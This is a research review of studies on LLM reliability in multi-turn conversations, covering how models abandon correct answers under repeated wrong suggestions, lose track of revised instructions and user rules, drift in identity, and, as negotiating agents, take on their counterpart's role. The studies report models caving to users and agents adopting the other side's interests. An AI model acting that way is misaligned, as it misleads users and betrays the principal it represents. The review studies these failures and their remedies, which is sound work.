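Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested how well 17 models distinguish good suggestions from bad ones. They took multiple-choice medical questions and presented the options one at a time. The model first chose between the correct answer and one wrong option. Each later turn suggested another wrong option, and the model could keep its answer or switch. Its score was the share of questions on which it kept the correct answer to the end:

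share kept = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here p₁ is the share of questions the model answers correctly at first, and each later p is the share of the remaining correct answers it keeps in that turn. If p is 95% in each of three turns, the model ends with 86% of the questions right.

Most models scored lower when the options came one at a time than when they saw them all at once (14 of 17 on two sets of questions and 16 of 17 on the third). The suggestions contained no new evidence, so the models had no good reason to abandon a correct answer. The researchers also removed the correct answer from some questions, which made "none of the above" the right choice. The table shows how many percentage points three models lost on clinical cases from a medical journal when the options came one at a time.

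| Model | Defending the correct answer | Defending "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16.8 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 29.4 | 41.5 |

GPT-5.2 was much better than GPT-4o at defending a correct answer, but it still often abandoned a correct "none of the above". A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on both measures if its first choice was correct, so Guo and colleagues added a test in which switching could be right. After a model had chosen "none of the above", they suggested either the correct answer or a wrong one. Models often failed to distinguish the two, accepting both at nearly the same rate, up to 50% in some cases.

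The 15 open models in the study had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models were generally more accurate when given all the options at once, but they were not reliably better at resisting suggestions. Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters lost 40 to 60 points when defending correct answers. The only models that sometimes did better with one option at a time had fewer than 5 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues conclude that greater size reduces some of these problems and worsens others, including the tendency to drop "none of the above" for a wrong suggestion.

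Across 1,180 conversations, *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025) reports that assistants that search the web also changed position often when the user framed the question differently. The amount of randomness in the models' output had no significant effect. Models that relied on fewer distinct sources changed position more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.43) and doesn't show that one caused the other.

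### Conflicts across the turns of a conversation

Several recent benchmarks test whether a model keeps track of a conversation, but none directly counts self-contradictions. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he needs 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses 2 every 15 minutes.

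On average, the 15 models kept only about 61% of the performance they achieved with the original instruction. They kept 95% when they received all the pieces in one message, so the rewording can't explain the drop. Models often answered too early, guessed the missing details and kept relying on those guesses after the user had supplied the real ones. They were too consistent in this respect, since a good answer required them to revise what they had written.

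Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested whether models keep following a rule that the user sets at the start, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. After 3 to 12 turns, they made two copies of the conversation, one where the user asked the next question and one where the user asked the model to state the rule. The seven models broke the rule 79 times, and in 70 of those cases they could still state it. Most failures therefore came from not applying the rule rather than forgetting it.

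Hy-MultiTurn, the benchmark of long Chinese conversations, tests how models handle revised information. In one task, the user sets a monthly price of 99, raises it and then changes it back, and the annual price is always 12 monthly payments minus 20%. The correct final prices are 99 a month and 950.40 a year. A model that repeats the higher price agrees with one of its own earlier messages but is wrong. On tasks like this, Grok 4.5 scored 90.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.8%. Ye and colleagues found that Gemini's earlier replies kept outdated values in the conversation, which conflicted with the user's corrections. When the researchers showed models only the user's side of the conversation, they made this kind of error less often.

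The table compares six pairs of models from these three studies, with both models in each pair from the same family. It leaves out Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Pro, which Ye and colleagues tested with different reasoning settings. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of these models, so the table relies on the usual assumption that "mini" and "Flash" models are smaller.

| Study | Measure | Smaller or lighter model | Larger model |
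|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | Share of original performance kept | Llama 3.1, 8 billion: 62.5% | Llama 3.3, 70 billion: 64.2% |
| Laban and colleagues | Share of original performance kept | GPT-4o-mini: 56.2% | GPT-4o: 57.9% |
| Laban and colleagues | Share of original performance kept | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 65.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 64.5% |
| Zhu and Yuan | Question answered and rule followed | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 100% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 96.0% |
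| Zhu and Yuan | Question answered and rule followed | GPT-5.4-mini: 98.4% | GPT-5.4: 94.4% |
| Ye and colleagues | Revised values, weighted score | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 66.9% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 71.4% |

The differences are small and go in both directions. Zhu and Yuan tested each model 125 times, so DeepSeek V4 Flash failed 0 times and Pro 5, while GPT-5.4-mini failed 2 times and GPT-5.4 failed 7. If the models in each pair were equally reliable, splits at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time for the DeepSeek pair and 18% for the GPT pair. GPT-5.4-mini's published overall score is 98.4%, but its results for the five types of rule average about 89%, so it's unclear which GPT model did better.

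Reasoning before answering usually helped with revised values. Ye and colleagues tested five models with and without reasoning, and four did better with it, though one gained less than a percentage point. The fifth, Kimi K2.5, fell from 59.3% to 49.9%.

### Does identity drift grow with size?

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, reported that larger models have less stable identities. They had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal questions, such as what friendship means to them. After 12, 24 and 36 questions, the model filled in 14 psychological questionnaires containing a total of 40 scales. A scale counted as stable if its score did not change significantly between these points. The table shows the number of stable scales for models without an assigned character.

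| Model | Personality (12 scales) | Relationships (17) | Motivation and emotion (11) | Total (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4 | 15 | 4 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 16 | 4 | 27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 9 | 3 | 19 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 11 | 8 | 1 | 20 |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 11 | 3 | 2 | 16 |

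The larger models have lower totals, but nearly all of the difference comes from the relationship scales. Within Mixtral and within Qwen2, both sizes had the same number of stable personality scales, as did the two smaller Llamas. Six of the relationship scales measure how the model rates its partner as a friend, and the 36 questions come from a psychology experiment designed to make strangers feel closer, so a change on those scales could be a reasonable response to the conversation.

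The small models also had less of an identity to lose. They often declined personal questions on the grounds that they were AI systems, while the larger ones invented memories and feelings. Choi and colleagues suggest that these invented details then influenced the larger models' later answers. The study therefore shows that larger models invented more personal details and that some of their questionnaire scores shifted, but not that they contradicted themselves more.

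Giving a model a character had mixed effects. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters went from 7 stable scales to 16 with goal-oriented characters and 10 with emotionally sensitive ones. GPT-4o went from 5 to 2 with goal-oriented characters and 6 with emotionally sensitive ones. The tests with characters used half as many conversations, which makes real changes harder to detect, so part of Llama's apparent gain may come from the smaller sample.

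### Agents that take over their partner's role

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) tests mistaken identity more directly. One AI agent acted as a customer and another as a seller in more than 2,500 conversations about cars, hotels and business supplies. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like hotel staff and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. A language model labeled which conversations contained such echoing, and its labels matched those of human annotators 91.1% of the time.

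Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and subject. Llama 3.1 echoed in 11.5% of conversations at 8 billion parameters and 9.1% at 70 billion, both lower rates than those of many larger commercial models. In medical consultations, the 8-billion model echoed 30% of the time, and the researchers observed no echoing from the 70-billion model. Size may therefore help within this family, but it can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of sales conversations and the 8-billion Llama in only 11.5%. Shekkizhar and colleagues think training data and later training matter more than size.

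OpenAI's GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply deals, while the newer GPT-5 echoed in only 2–10%. More reasoning is not enough to explain the drop, since models with reasoning echoed almost as often on average as those without it (32.8% and 37.7%), and the rate hardly changed between low and high reasoning settings.

Echoing usually began after about seven turns, and the agents still completed 93% of their tasks. A company that checked only whether the agents had booked a room would miss the echoing. These rates don't apply directly to ordinary chats, because a person would probably notice if their own assistant started selling to them.

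### Training a model to stay in character

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measured self-contradiction and drift from a character separately. They gave models written descriptions of characters to play: a student, a patient in therapy or a partner in casual conversation. A language model then judged whether each line fit the description and whether it agreed with all of the speaker's earlier lines.

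The two scores could differ widely. In casual conversation, Llama with 8 billion parameters rarely contradicted itself, scoring 0.992 for agreeing with its earlier lines, but it drifted out of character, scoring only 0.619 for fitting its description. Mistral with 7 billion parameters scored 0.955 for fitting the description and Gemma with 2 billion scored 0.871, so the largest of the three models was the least faithful to its character.

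The researchers then trained the Llama model with reinforcement learning, using the judge's score for how well it fit the description as the reward. The model stayed the same size, but its score rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. This is good evidence that training can keep a model closer to its character. However, the same kind of judge supplied the reward and measured the result, and earlier work with the DECODE detector showed that such scores can improve more than human ratings do. People also found the trained model more consistent, but they checked only 10 of its conversations.

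Human judgments of this kind are uncertain. Average agreement between the study's human raters was low, with kappa reported as 0.303 in a table but 0.063 in the text. Abdulhai and colleagues also acknowledge that their training may penalize justified changes. A simulated patient with depression should not recover after one kind sentence, as sometimes happened with models without this training, but a patient who never responds to therapy would also be unrealistic.

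### Size, context, training and role markers

Newer models have improved on some of these tests. GPT-5.2 got better at defending correct answers, and GPT-5 got better at staying in role. The cause of either improvement is unclear because OpenAI changed many things between models. Experiments that change one thing at a time provide better evidence about causes.

A longer context window lets a model read more of the conversation but doesn't ensure that it uses what it reads. Laban and colleagues had the simulated user repeat all earlier information in each new message. On four tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 65.3%, still below the 93.0% it reached with the original instruction. The model could already read every earlier message, so the repetition must have helped by making the information more prominent. The same explanation fits the 2021 experiment in which a chatbot improved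 when it reread its character description, but not when it could only read more text.

Training can close most of this gap without making a model larger. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to handle instructions spread over several turns, using each model's own answers to the full instructions as examples. Models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance. Because each model learned from its own answers, it must already have had most of the necessary ability. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that the problem comes from a mismatch between what the user intends and what the model understands, not a lack of ability.

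Both this self-training and the training for staying in character targeted the fault directly. Ordinary training on human preferences has a less clear effect and may even be harmful. Guo and colleagues cite research that partly attributes models' habit of agreeing with users to such training, and Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that it makes simulated patients too cheerful. Neither study compares the same model before and after this training, so neither can measure its effect.

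Explicit role markers have stronger support. Shekkizhar and colleagues required agents to state their role in a separate field with each message, and echoing fell to about 9%. They left out the Gemini models, which included the one that echoed most, so this figure should not be compared with the average for all models. Still, the result agrees with the *SPASM* experiment, in which human annotators found no echoing once messages were labeled "self" and "partner". Firmer instructions not to adopt the other side's interests helped less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed at about the same rate regardless.

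Reminders can also keep a model consistent when it should change. Zhu and Yuan put the user's rule before each new request, which recovered 62% of the compliance that models had lost. But when the user changed or withdrew the rule and the reminder stayed the same, models followed the old rule in 74.3% of cases. Updating the reminder stopped this.
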